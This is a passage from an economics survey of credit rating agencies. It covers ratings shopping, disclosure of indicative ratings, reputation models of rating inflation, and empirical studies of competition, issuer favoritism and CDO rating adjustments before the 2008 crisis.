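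The corrected rating is still more accurate than a single verdict chosen at random, which has an error variance of s². Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that this depends on the shape of the errors. If errors are normal, very large overestimates are rare, so the highest of several verdicts tends to fall within a fairly narrow range. Exponential errors have a thicker upper tail, so the highest of three verdicts has an error variance of 1.36s² after correction, and the investor would have been better off with one random verdict. The shape of rating agencies' errors on complex securities is hard to know, but a model that occasionally misses a serious danger could produce the large overestimates that make selection harmful.

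To make the correction, investors need to know how many verdicts each issuer sought, and they usually don't. Suppose half of issuers seek one verdict and publish it, while the other half seek three and publish the best. An investor who knows these proportions but cannot tell the issuers apart can subtract the average inflation, 0.42s, from every rating. On average, this leaves ratings 0.42s too low for issuers that sought one verdict and 0.42s too high for those that sought three. The overall error variance is 0.96s², only slightly lower than if every issuer had sought one verdict, even though issuers now pay for two on average. The deduction also penalizes issuers that sought only one verdict, which gives them a reason to seek more.

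*Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky 2025, work in progress) examines this waste in a more general setting. A sender pays for each draw and shows only the highest one to a reader, who cannot see how many draws the sender took. Because the reader expects the sender to have searched, the sender has to search just to avoid looking worse than he is. Even if each draw is cheap, he spends a significant amount, and on average the search does not improve the reader's opinion of him. The sender would spend little if the reader could see the number of draws.

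### Why investors may distrust a missing rating

If investors know which agencies an issuer consulted, they may not need to correct for bias, because the issuer may publish every rating. Suppose investors know that an issuer has two ratings but see only one, an A. If they assume that the hidden rating is a BB, every issuer whose hidden rating is better than BB gains by publishing it. The ratings that remain hidden must then be BB or worse, so investors lower their guess to, say, B. Now issuers with a hidden BB gain by publishing. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only issuers with the worst possible rating have no reason to publish, and rational investors assume that any rating they know is hidden is that bad.

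Skreta and Veldkamp expected unraveling in their model if investors fully understood shopping, and they suggested that new regulation might then be unnecessary. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, show that unraveling also requires investors to know which ratings exist. Investors may not know, because an issuer can ask an agency for an indicative rating, a preliminary assessment, without telling anyone.

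In one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's examples, a project costs 1 and pays 2 if it succeeds. Good projects always succeed and bad ones always fail, but nobody knows in advance which are which. Forty percent are good, so an unrated project has an expected payoff of 0.80 and is not worth building. Each agency honestly rates a project high or low and is right 90% of the time. One high rating raises the expected payoff to 1.71. A high and a low rating together leave it at 0.80.

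If investors can see which agencies the issuer has consulted, the issuer buys one rating, and builds and sells the project only if that rating is high. If investors cannot see this, an issuer with one high rating may buy a second and hide it if it is low. With the fees the agencies set in this example, about 68% of issuers with one high rating buy a second.

Out of 1,000 projects, 420 get a high first rating, and about 285 of their issuers buy a second one. It is high for about 224 projects, whose issuers publish both ratings, and low for about 61, whose issuers hide it. Investors therefore see about 196 projects with a single high rating, of which 61, or 31%, have a hidden low one. They know these proportions and reduce the price accordingly:

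1.71 − 0.31 × (1.71 − 0.80) ≈ 1.43

Investors are not fooled on average, but a project with a single published high rating now fails 29% of the time, against 14% if contacts were public. The 61 issuers with a hidden low rating sell projects worth 0.80 for 1.43, the same price that issuers who bought only one rating get for projects worth 1.71. The harm goes beyond this transfer, because each of the 61 issuers spends 1 to build a project that it knows is worth only 0.80. These projects would also go ahead with public contacts, since each had a high first rating, but nobody would have paid for 285 second ratings that stopped no project. Sangiorgi and Spatt also describe another possible outcome, in which issuers seek a second rating only after a low first one. Those that then get a high rating publish it alone and build projects that public contacts would have stopped.

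This weakens the argument that shopping is harmless once investors know about it. Kronlund found that corporate bond investors demand higher yields when ratings are biased upward, but even if this makes prices fair on average, it does not prevent bad investments. Some readers also correct poorly for the bias. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment on a similar game, in which participants who selected the evidence behaved much as the theory predicted, while those who evaluated it departed significantly from the theory. The selectors always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

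Agencies have little reason to end the secrecy themselves. The chance to hide a bad rating makes a second rating more valuable to an issuer, so an agency can charge more for it. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, agencies that can choose whether to make their contacts with issuers public may well keep them secret, even though issuers as a group would do better if they could commit not to shop. Sangiorgi and Spatt therefore want regulators to require issuers to disclose indicative ratings. The SEC proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it.

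Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Skreta and Veldkamp note that the line between informal advice and a rating is easy to blur, and that an issuer can change a security slightly after a bad rating and claim the rating no longer applies. An arranger that tries twenty versions of a deal on an agency's published model and submits the best one contacts the agency only once, so one could learn almost nothing about the search from a count of contacts.

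### Do more agencies make the problem worse?

Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that if the issuer publishes only the most favorable rating, adding agencies will increase the bias or at best leave it unchanged. The table of notches supports this, since the best of ten verdicts is inflated by almost twice as much as the best of three. Their claim is about bias, and the effect on accuracy depends on whether the investor corrects for the bias. For an investor who takes the published rating at face value, the average squared error rises from s² with one verdict to 1.28s² with three and 2.71s² with ten. For one who knows the number of verdicts and makes that correction, it falls from s² to 0.56s² and then 0.34s², provided the agencies' errors are normally distributed.

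An issuer also doesn't necessarily consult every agency in the market. Each indicative rating takes money or time, and investors may not accept a rating from an agency they have never heard of. Skreta and Veldkamp acknowledge that the bias stays constant if issuers do not seek more ratings, but add that competition could lower the fees and encourage issuers to seek more.

Investors can also limit the bias by insisting on more than one published rating. If an issuer consults three agencies and has to publish two ratings, it will hide the lowest. The average of the two published ratings is then too high by 0.42s, half the inflation of the best alone. The lower of the two is the middle rating of the three, so an investor who relies on it faces no bias. This protection weakens as the issuer consults more agencies. With ten, the second-highest rating is about 1.00s too high, according to a table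 from the University of Washington.

A single agency that rated every bond would eliminate shopping, but Skreta and Veldkamp concede that a regulated monopoly would have little incentive to do the job well.

### Could ratings ordered by investors disappear?

Skreta and Veldkamp see ratings ordered by investors as a cure for the bias, but warn that the market for them could collapse even if nobody copied ratings illegally. In the earlier example, a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $10,000 to each of fifty funds. Suppose competition pushes the price down to the cost divided by the number of buyers. If all fifty funds buy, each pays $2,000 and gains $8,000. But if no other fund is buying, a single fund would have to pay the whole $100,000 for a rating worth $10,000 to it, so it doesn't buy either. Both outcomes are stable, because no fund can do better by changing its decision alone.

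Funds can also learn about a rating from the security's price. If the funds that bought the rating bid less, others can infer that it was poor. The more funds buy the rating, the more others can learn from the price, and the less another fund gains by paying for it. Some funds will therefore probably go without a rating even if the market for ratings survives. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that if this market collapses, security prices could be less accurate than they were with biased ratings that issuers paid for.

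The argument shows that a collapse is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is. An agency could avoid the problem by signing up enough subscribers before it starts work. A large fund might also find a rating valuable enough to pay for alone, and Skreta and Veldkamp accept that this is realistic for complex securities, whose buyers are mostly institutions. Investors did pay for bond ratings for about sixty years before 1970. The greater risk may be to small bond issues with many minor holders, where no single investor has enough at stake to pay for a rating and signing up many investors would be expensive for an agency.

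## Why did reputation and competition not keep the agencies accurate?

Rating agencies usually answer the charge of bias by pointing to their reputation. They argue that issuers pay for ratings because investors believe them, so an agency known for inflated ratings would soon lose its customers, and no single fee is worth that risk. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) collects several statements of this defense. A former executive vice president of Moody's said in 1995 that the firm's track record was its "bread and butter". In June 2007, a month before the mass downgrades began, a stock analyst reported that S&P considered its reputation more important than its revenue.

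The economists Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation leads agencies to make sound assessments even if issuers pay, and they worry more about regulators' reliance on ratings. Covitz and Harrison, who studied Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, also concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. But reputation only restrains an agency that expects to lose more from inflating a rating than it gains, which depends on how likely investors are to notice the inflation and how much income the agency would then lose.

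### When inflating a rating pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this choice. An agency sets a fee and examines an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, while a bad one sometimes does. The agency forms a private opinion, which may be wrong, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns nothing from a low one.

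Some investors are sophisticated and allow for the agency's incentives. The others are trusting and take ratings at face value. They might be pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the fund's investments perform. If an investment defaults, investors find out what the agency really thought of it. They forgive an honest mistake, but they ignore an agency that lied from then on. The agency therefore gives a high rating to an investment it thinks is bad if:

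fee > e × p × ρ

Here e is the probability that the agency's opinion is right, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the reputation cost, the future income the agency would lose. The product ep is the probability that an investment the agency thinks is bad will default and expose the lie.

Suppose an agency earns a fee of 1 for inflating a rating, and its reputation is worth 8 in future income, which it loses if investors catch the lie. If the chance of being caught is 10%, lying costs the agency 0.8 on average, which is less than the fee, so it inflates the rating. If the chance is 20%, lying costs 1.6 on average and the agency tells the truth.

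The fee depends on how many investors trust the rating. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from an agency that rates everything highly, so an inflated rating helps the issuer only with trusting investors. Suppose the issuer could raise 11 without a rating, and 16 with a high rating if every investor trusted it. If 75% of investors trust the rating and the rest refuse to buy, the issuer raises 12, so the rating is worth 1 to it. If 85% trust the rating, it is worth 2.6. If fewer than about 69% trust it, it is worth nothing.

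These numbers are invented, but under the model's assumptions an inflated rating can be worth buying only if more than half of investors are trusting. That is a demanding requirement, but Bolton and colleagues make it more plausible by noting that a manager who may buy only highly rated securities behaves much like a trusting investor. They also cite evidence from Adelino that the initial yields on AAA mortgage securities did not predict which ones would do badly later, although the yields on lower-rated tranches did. We would expect this if buyers of AAA securities knew little beyond the rating.

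The model is too favorable to the defense in one respect, because it assumes investors can tell from a default whether the agency lied, and real investors rarely can. The defense also understates the temptation to lie by counting only a single fee, since the same banks brought the agencies repeated deals. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, twelve arrangers accounted for 80% of the business.

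### Why inflation rises in booms

The table starts with an agency that has reason to be honest and changes one condition at a time. Any one of the three changes is enough to make inflating ratings profitable.

| Situation | Fee | Chance of exposure | Future income | Expected loss | Agency's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | honest |
| Defaults become rarer | 1 | 10% | 8 | 0.8 | inflates |
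| More investors are trusting | 2.6 | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | inflates |
| The agency expects less future business | 1 | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | inflates |

Defaults are rare in a boom, and investors who have not lost money for years have less reason to check ratings for themselves. Early in a boom, an agency expects years of high fees, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation. Near the end, it earns high fees now but expects lower ones later, so it has less reason to do so. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also include competition for analysts among the conditions that change the value of a reputation over the cycle.

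In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues calculate how much an agency loses when its reputation is damaged, instead of assuming an amount. An agency always inflates ratings in the second period, because it has no later income to protect. It is honest in the first period only if second-period profits matter to it at least 1/(e × p) times as much as current profits, where e × p is the chance that an inflated rating is exposed. If that chance is 10%, second-period profits have to matter at least ten times as much as current profits.

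The timing of the mortgage rating failures fits this account. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that between 2005 and mid-2007, as the volume of new mortgage securities rose sharply, AAA tranches had less protection against losses relative to the risk of the deals. However, honest agencies whose models relied on data from years of rising house prices would also have made their worst mistakes at the peak, so the timing is weak evidence that the agencies inflated ratings on purpose.

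### When the income at risk is small

An agency that rates many kinds of debt could lose business in all of them if investors catch it inflating ratings in one. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, show that this threat keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. If mortgage securities bring in 10% of an agency's income, inflating their ratings would put the other 90% at risk for a small gain. If they bring in half, the agency has more to gain from inflating their ratings and less other income to lose. Agencies came to depend more on complex products before the crisis. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn write that the growth in the industry's profits was concentrated in structured products such as mortgage securities and CDOs.

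In a model by Mathis and colleagues, when complex products dominate an agency's business, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. The usual defense of the agencies implies the reverse. An agency can build a good name through accurate ratings and then use it to sell inflated ones, which are worth more to issuers because investors believe them. Mathis and colleagues support this with evidence that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. An honest agency that was growing more optimistic about house prices could have produced the same rise. To weaken the conflict of interest, Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which the agency would no longer get its fee directly from the issuer.

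Regulation can also reduce what an agency has to lose, because issuers still need ratings to satisfy rules after investors stop believing them. Suppose 5 of the agency's 8 in future income comes from ratings needed only to satisfy a rule. If the agency is exposed, it loses only the other 3. With a 20% chance of exposure, its expected loss is 0.6, so it inflates the rating for a fee of 1.

Rules based on ratings could make the ratings either more or less informative, according to a finding by Opp, Opp and Harris that Lee and Schantl (2018) report in *Financial Reporting and Credit Ratings*. Opp, Opp and Harris studied a single agency that decides how much information to gather when its ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat them. So removing ratings from regulation would not necessarily make them more accurate, though it would make the agency's income depend more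 on whether investors believe its ratings.

### Why a second agency may not help

Competition could strengthen reputation, because investors and issuers can punish a bad agency more easily if they have another to turn to. But competition also lowers future profits, so an agency has less to lose from a damaged reputation. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a second high rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each of two agencies charges less than a single agency would. This reduces both the gain from lying and the future income that lying puts at risk. In the two-period version, these effects cancel out, and the two agencies inflate ratings under the same conditions as a monopoly.

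Ratings shopping can also make adding a second agency harmful, even when both agencies are honest. Suppose there are 100 good and 100 bad investments, and each agency is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. A single agency gives 100 high ratings, 10 of them to bad investments. With two agencies, 36 investments get one high and one low rating, and half of those investments are bad. The issuers hide the low rating, so a trusting investor who sees only the high one thinks the investment has a 10% chance of being bad, when the chance is 50%. Trusting investors therefore buy too much of these investments. Issuers also set terms that only trusting investors will accept, so sophisticated investors buy none, even where it would have made sense for them to buy a smaller amount.

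For this reason, Bolton and colleagues find that one honest agency is better for the market than two honest ones, although two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. The best arrangement in their model is to make issuers buy and publish ratings from both agencies. Investors then get all the information, and neither agency can win business by being lenient. This suggests that adding a second agency causes problems mainly because issuers can refuse its rating.

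Bolton and colleagues therefore propose that issuers pay the whole fee before they see a rating, and that agencies publish every rating an issuer orders. Paying upfront removes the agency's immediate reward for a high rating, but the issuer could still hide a low one if publication were optional. In their model, the two rules together would eliminate both rating inflation and ratings shopping.

Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that a bank with another deal next month can still reward a lenient agency by hiring it again. Upfront payment also gives an agency little reason to do careful work, because it gets the same fee whatever it does. Bolton and colleagues therefore want regulators to enforce minimum standards for the agencies' methods.

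Lizzeri's work on competition between certifiers, which Lee and Schantl summarize, also suggests that the timing of payment matters. In his model, the client buys certification before learning the result. A monopolist then reveals little, while perfectly competing certifiers may reveal everything they know for a minimal fee. Competition can therefore improve ratings if clients have to commit before seeing the result, but it can worsen them if clients can see the result first.

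The proposed rules would do little about issuers that redesign a security until it just qualifies for a high rating. Bolton and colleagues examine this practice in an extension of their model and conclude that tranching serves only to deceive trusting investors. But they assume that every investor is trusting and that tranching has no other benefit, so the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The extension still shows that investors can buy too much of a security even when the agency applies its standard honestly and risks no loss of reputation.

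### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested how competition from Fitch affected S&P's and Moody's corporate bond ratings. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn measured competition by Fitch's share of the three agencies' ratings in each industry and year from 1995 to 2006. To separate the effect of competition from other differences, they controlled for changes common to all industries in each year and for each industry's permanent characteristics.

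S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share raised company ratings by 0.19 notches on average, or about one notch for every fifth company. When Becker and Milbourn also controlled for each company's accounts and permanent traits, the effect fell to one notch for every ninth company. For individual bonds, it was about one notch for every 17th bond. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a high rating.

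Higher ratings could mean that the companies had become safer, so Becker and Milbourn also tested how informative the ratings were. When Fitch's share was 31% rather than 13%, the relationship between ratings and bond yields was about a third weaker. The ratings were also worse at separating companies that would default from those that would not. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years at the lower share, but only 2.2 times as likely at the higher share. This difference is large, but it rests on just 186 defaults, 40 of them by companies with investment-grade ratings.

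Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation. S&P and Moody's have a policy of rating nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company cannot suppress a low rating from either of them. Companies that hired Fitch also tended to have lower ratings from the other two, which would hide a positive effect of competition on ratings rather than create one.

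A more serious concern is that Fitch might have expanded in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no meaningful relationship between Fitch's share and several measures of borrowing and profitability. They also replaced the actual share with one predicted from 1995 data, assuming that Fitch would reach about 35% of every industry by 2006. Fitch's predicted share would then grow by nearly 3 percentage points a year in an industry where it started at 5%, but by only half a point where it started at 30%. With this predicted share, the estimated effect grew to about half a notch. Because the estimates varied considerably, Becker and Milbourn treat them as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size.

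*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) challenged the result, finding no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. The controls in the earlier study removed only differences that stayed the same over time. An industry whose business was changing might have attracted Fitch and also received higher ratings for reasons unrelated to competition. The same problem could affect the findings on yields and defaults, although the lack of a relationship with the level of ratings does not by itself refute them.

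Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated, so the Fitch study does not establish a general rule about competition. Still, neither study of Fitch found that its growth made corporate ratings stricter, as supporters of competition had hoped. The Fitch study also provides little evidence about the mortgage failures, because Fitch was already a large competitor in structured products and no comparable change took place there.

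### When reputation should work

Reputation should keep an evaluator accurate if people see its errors soon, can attribute them to the evaluator, and penalize it for them. Credit ratings meet these three conditions poorly.

Agencies often first rate a corporate bond ten or twenty years before it matures. In Becker and Milbourn's data, no company rated AA- or higher defaulted within three years, so investors could not use defaults over that period to tell a careful AAA rating from a careless one. Stock analysts get feedback much sooner because they make short-term predictions, and Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition improved the analysts' work. Faster feedback may not be the only reason competition helped, since stock analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations.

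A bond's rating may have been reasonable even if the bond defaults. Suppose an agency claims that each bond in a group has a 1% chance of default, and the true chance is 2%. An investor who accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest agency would need to follow about 800 bonds to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. This assumes that defaults are independent. If many bonds default together in a recession, 800 may not be enough, because the agency can blame bad luck. Investors also have difficulty singling out one agency when its rivals made the same mistake.

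Reputation keeps an agency accurate only if someone who wants accuracy punishes inaccurate ratings. The three largest agencies kept nearly all of their market after 2008. Investors whose guidelines named these agencies could not easily switch, and issuers had no reason to abandon an agency for being too generous. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, an article from Competition Policy International, quotes a warning that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades.

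S&P lost substantial business in commercial mortgage securities after a procedural mistake shut it out of a large part of that market. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, compared its later ratings with other agencies' ratings in the same market. They found that S&P eased its standards relative to its competitors, and that issuers began to hire it for more deals again.

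## How much of the rating failure came from who paid?

To measure the effect of payment, we would need to know how the agencies would have rated the same mortgage securities if someone else had paid them. Nobody can observe that, so economists have asked whether the agencies were more generous to the issuers that brought them the most business. We would expect this pattern if fees distorted ratings, but not if the agencies only made honest mistakes about house prices.

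If an agency had raised every issuer's ratings by one notch to keep its clients happy, a study that compared large clients with small ones would not detect the inflation.

### Large issuers in the boom

The ten largest issuers of mortgage securities sold between 55% and 68% of each year's new securities from 2000 to 2006, so an agency had a strong reason to keep each of them as a client. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) compared the securities that large and small issuers sold in those years, measuring an issuer's size by its share of the previous year's deals.

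Large issuers came to get more of each deal rated AAA than small ones, but differences in the loans and the issuers seem to account for most of the gap. The median deal was just over 96% AAA for both groups in 2000, and by 2006 the large issuers were about 10 percentage points ahead. When He and colleagues controlled for those differences, an issuer with a tenth of the market got only about 2 points more than a very small one. Even this gap vanished when they compared each issuer only with itself in other years. They reply that such a comparison discards most of the useful variation, because Countrywide, Lehman and GM were among the ten largest issuers every year. That is reasonable, but it also means that the data can hardly separate the effect of an issuer's size from the effects of its other lasting characteristics.

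He and colleagues also knew less about the loans than the agencies did, so they looked at how investors judged the risk. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a benchmark rate. If two tranches are both rated AAA and investors demand a larger spread on one, they presumably consider it riskier. In 2006, the spread on a AAA tranche from an issuer with a tenth of the market was about 13% larger than on one from a very small issuer. When they controlled for each issuer's permanent characteristics, the difference was about 10%, or about 0.15 percentage points on the average spread of 1.47 points. They found no significant difference outside the boom years.

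By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' securities from the boom had also fallen about 10 percentage points further than those of similar tranches from small issuers. For AAA tranches, however, this result did not hold after controlling for permanent characteristics.

Investors evidently trusted these ratings less, but they could have done so without any favoritism by the agencies. Efing and Hau (2013) point out in *Structured Debt Ratings* that a rating estimates how likely a default is, while investors also care about when it would happen. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of default, but one would default only in a national slump, when the investor's other assets are also losing value. That bond should pay more interest even if the agency correctly rated both the same. Large issuers' deals depended more heavily on a few states, though He and colleagues tried to control for this.

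Large issuers may also have been better at finding risky loans that the agencies' models overlooked, since they could learn from dozens of deals. A study by He and colleagues found that differences in the size of the AAA share explained almost none of the extra yield, and the researchers infer that large issuers put worse loans into their deals. An agency that honestly applied the same flawed model to everyone could have produced this result.

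### When one agency gets more of the business

An issuer's market share doesn't show whether the issuer mattered more to S&P than to Fitch. Bank of America, for example, brought S&P $157 billion of securities from 1999 to 2011 but brought Fitch $89 billion. In the published version of *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), Efing and Hau used such differences to test whether an agency was more generous to an issuer that gave it more business. They studied 672 deals, most of which had ratings from more than one agency, and measured how much of the issuer's debt each agency rated in the six months before and after each deal. They controlled for early missed payments on the loans, reserves and guarantees, and each issuer's permanent characteristics.

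To compare whole deals, Efing and Hau replaced each tranche's rating with the extra interest that investors typically demanded for that rating compared with AAA. A AAA rating counted as zero and a BBB rating as 0.78 percentage points. A deal that is 90% AAA and 10% BBB therefore scores:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.078

If the agency agrees to rate half of the BBB slice AAA, the score falls to 0.039.

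Efing and Hau estimated that when an issuer brought an agency roughly four times as much business, which is one standard deviation on their scale, the agency's ratings improved the score by about 0.04 points. They describe this as 41% of the average score, although an exact calculation from their coefficient gives 34%. If investors took the ratings at face value, the issuer of a $1 billion deal would save about $400,000 a year in interest. The effect was more than two and a half times as strong in 2004–2006 as before the boom, and stronger for deals with more tranches.

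Moody's left 33% of the average deal below AAA, but only 26% for the top tenth of its clients. Safer loans are unlikely to explain the difference, because where Efing and Hau had loan data, those clients' borrowers were slightly more likely to have fallen behind on their payments.

The possibility that generous ratings attracted the business is harder to rule out. If Fitch's method produces higher ratings for one lender's loans than S&P's does, the lender will bring more deals to Fitch and get higher ratings on them, even if Fitch's analysts never think about fees. Efing and Hau's measure includes business from the six months after a deal, when an issuer may be responding to the rating it has just received, so the timing doesn't show whether the business led to the ratings or the ratings led to the business.

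Only 52 of the 672 deals were North American, so the estimate is a poor guide to the size of any favors in the American subprime market. Efing and Hau found a similar effect in a larger sample of 4,337 deals, but most of the observations lacked some data on the loans or investor protections.

### Ratings above the agency's own model

An issuer that exploits a flawed model or picks the most lenient agency can get a high rating that the agency's calculations support. Neither strategy explains why an agency would give a higher rating than its own model does. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that S&P frequently allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. These adjustments grew over time and were largest for the CDOs with the worst model results. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe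 downgrades.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) recount in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that the adjustments were not explained by the quality of the CDO's manager or similar factors, which could have given a rating committee good reason to overrule the model. In a working paper, Griffin and Tang also found that the model's results were more accurate than the ratings S&P gave.

The adjustments may still have come from bad judgment rather than a wish to favor clients. AAA tranches usually made up 75 to 80% of a CDO, and an analyst used to this might have dismissed an unusually low result as a quirk of the model. The adjustments also cannot explain the whole failure, because the model assumed too little correlation. Even a AAA tranche of the size it supported would have been too large.

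### One rating or two?

If issuers shop among honest agencies, investors should be suspicious of a security with only one rating, because a second agency may have refused to match it. Two AAA ratings should be reassuring. If agencies cater to issuers, the second rating means less, because the agency may have lowered its standards to win the business. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) found that securities with one rating did worse, as shopping predicts, but Griffin and colleagues found that they did better.

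| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 30,499 securities held by 534 CDOs | AAA tranches of 2,790 CDOs |
| Comparison | one agency against two or three | Moody's or S&P alone against both |
| Followed until | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Share with one rating | 6% of securities | 11% of deals |
| Result for those with one rating | 6 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to suffer a downgrade | about a third of the odds of a formal default notice |

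Benmelech and Dlugosz's result depends on their controls for each security's type and year of issue. In the raw data, the agencies had downgraded 13% of the securities with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that harder-to-evaluate securities may have needed more ratings. Controls for broad types of security may only partly correct for this.

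Their sample also contains only securities that someone had chosen to put into a CDO. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) reports that such securities did far worse than similar ones outside CDOs and more often had three ratings, so findings from this sample may not hold for mortgage securities in general. Their data end before many of the worst downgrades.

Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves, not the securities inside them. When they restricted their sample to CDOs that held asset-backed securities, like those Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, dual-rated CDOs still did worse, so the type of CDO is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

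The two results can both be true because a missing rating probably meant different things in the two markets. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 14% of residential mortgage securities had only one rating, compared with less than 1% of CDO tranches. A mortgage security with one rating might well have failed to get a second. But two ratings were normal for a CDO, and Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers may have pushed to get both ratings for weak deals, or sold dual-rated deals to less sophisticated investors. Investors accepted about 0.05 percentage points less interest on AAA tranches from CDOs with both ratings, apparently because they thought these tranches were safer.

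Catering alone would make the second rating uninformative, but it doesn't explain why CDOs with two ratings did worse. The few CDOs with one rating may have been unusual in ways that neither theory covers. Comparing how both agencies rated the same CDO is therefore more useful.

### How agencies that disagreed gave the same rating

Griffin and colleagues obtained detailed assumptions from both Moody's and S&P for 716 CDOs. The two agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30% on average, and their default correlations by 57%. When they ran both sets through the same model, the size of the AAA tranche differed by 10.5%. Yet across the full sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, both gave it AAA for 96% of the money invested.

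Two honest agencies could reach this agreement if arrangers always made the AAA tranche small enough to satisfy the stricter model. Neither agency would then have to approve more AAA than its own model allowed, but both did. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P approved about 7% more than its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying assets were more lenient by a similar amount, Moody's approved about 3.5% more than its own model allowed.

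Larger adjustments predicted worse downgrades, although the adjusted CDOs should have done well if the adjustments contained good information. This is evidence against the possibility that honest agencies moved toward a rival's view because they correctly thought the rival knew something. The agency that had originally considered a CDO's assets riskier also tended to downgrade it more severely than its rival did.

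The strongest evidence for catering is that S&P's adjustments rose with Moody's leniency and later proved unjustified, judging by the downgrades that followed. But the agencies themselves decide when to downgrade. If they returned to their original models after the market collapsed, deals with larger adjustments would get larger downgrades even if those deals did not lose more money.

Shopping still matters even where there is evidence of catering, because an agency has reason to match a lenient rival only if the issuer can take its business to that rival.

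### The case for honest error

Rating agencies have an interest in arguing that they made an honest mistake, since the alternative is that they sold favorable ratings. Richard Gugliada, formerly of S&P, made a version of this argument when he blamed S&P's correlation figures. He had his own reputation to protect, but he may still have been right.

The best evidence that the banks and the rating agencies made the same mistake is that the banks lost money too. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that by February 2009 financial institutions had written down $218 billion on CDOs built from asset-backed securities, more than four times their write-downs on corporate debt. Merrill Lynch wrote down $26 billion on these CDOs and UBS $22 billion. Both had negotiated with the agencies over the CDOs' ratings, and we would expect a bank that knew the ratings were false to keep less of the debt. But a bank might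 keep a AAA tranche without believing the rating, because an employee can profit from a deal that later hurts the bank, and because high ratings reduced the capital that banks had to hold.

Error also explains the timing better than payment alone, since issuers had been paying for decades before the mortgage ratings failed. By then, however, the agencies had more to lose. At the peak, Moody's got 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from rating corporate bonds, according to He and colleagues.

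Honest error alone, however, does not easily explain why an agency's mistakes grew with the business an issuer gave it, unless issuers were exploiting those mistakes. Nor does it explain why the agencies kept making unjustified adjustments above their own models' results when a rival was more lenient. Griffin and colleagues add that the agencies could have learned how uncertain their correlation estimates were by comparing them with their competitor's, which weakens the claim that the error was impossible to see.

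The agencies' poor loan data were partly an error and partly a business decision. Frank Raiter claimed that S&P's management would not pay for a better model. He had an interest in blaming his superiors, but other evidence that the agencies underinvested makes his claim plausible. If a better model would have cost an agency money and made its clients unhappy, the fact that issuers paid for ratings helps explain why the error lasted.

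### Ratings in the right order

Defenders of the agencies can also point out that lower-rated mortgage securities generally did worse than higher-rated ones. Mandel's ten-year comparison showed this, and S&P published similar figures in September 2007. But Mandel was defending issuer-pays, and S&P had an interest in restoring its reputation.

Market prices also followed the order of the ratings. In September 2008, an index of A-rated subprime securities from the first half of 2006 stood at 8.54 cents on the dollar, and the matching BBB index at 5.35. So ratings can rank securities correctly even when the higher-rated ones have lost more than nine-tenths of their value.

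A correct ranking within a deal is also weak evidence of the agency's skill, because the rules for bearing losses almost guarantee it. Even an agency that never looked at the loans would get the order right if it gave the highest rating to the securities that bear losses last. A better test compares securities that have the same rating but come from different deals. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery did this for subprime and Alt-A securities in a study cited by He and colleagues. Simple, observable measures of loan risk still helped predict which securities would default, so the agencies had left useful information out of their ratings. They might have done so to please issuers or through carelessness.

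### When there were almost no new deals to win

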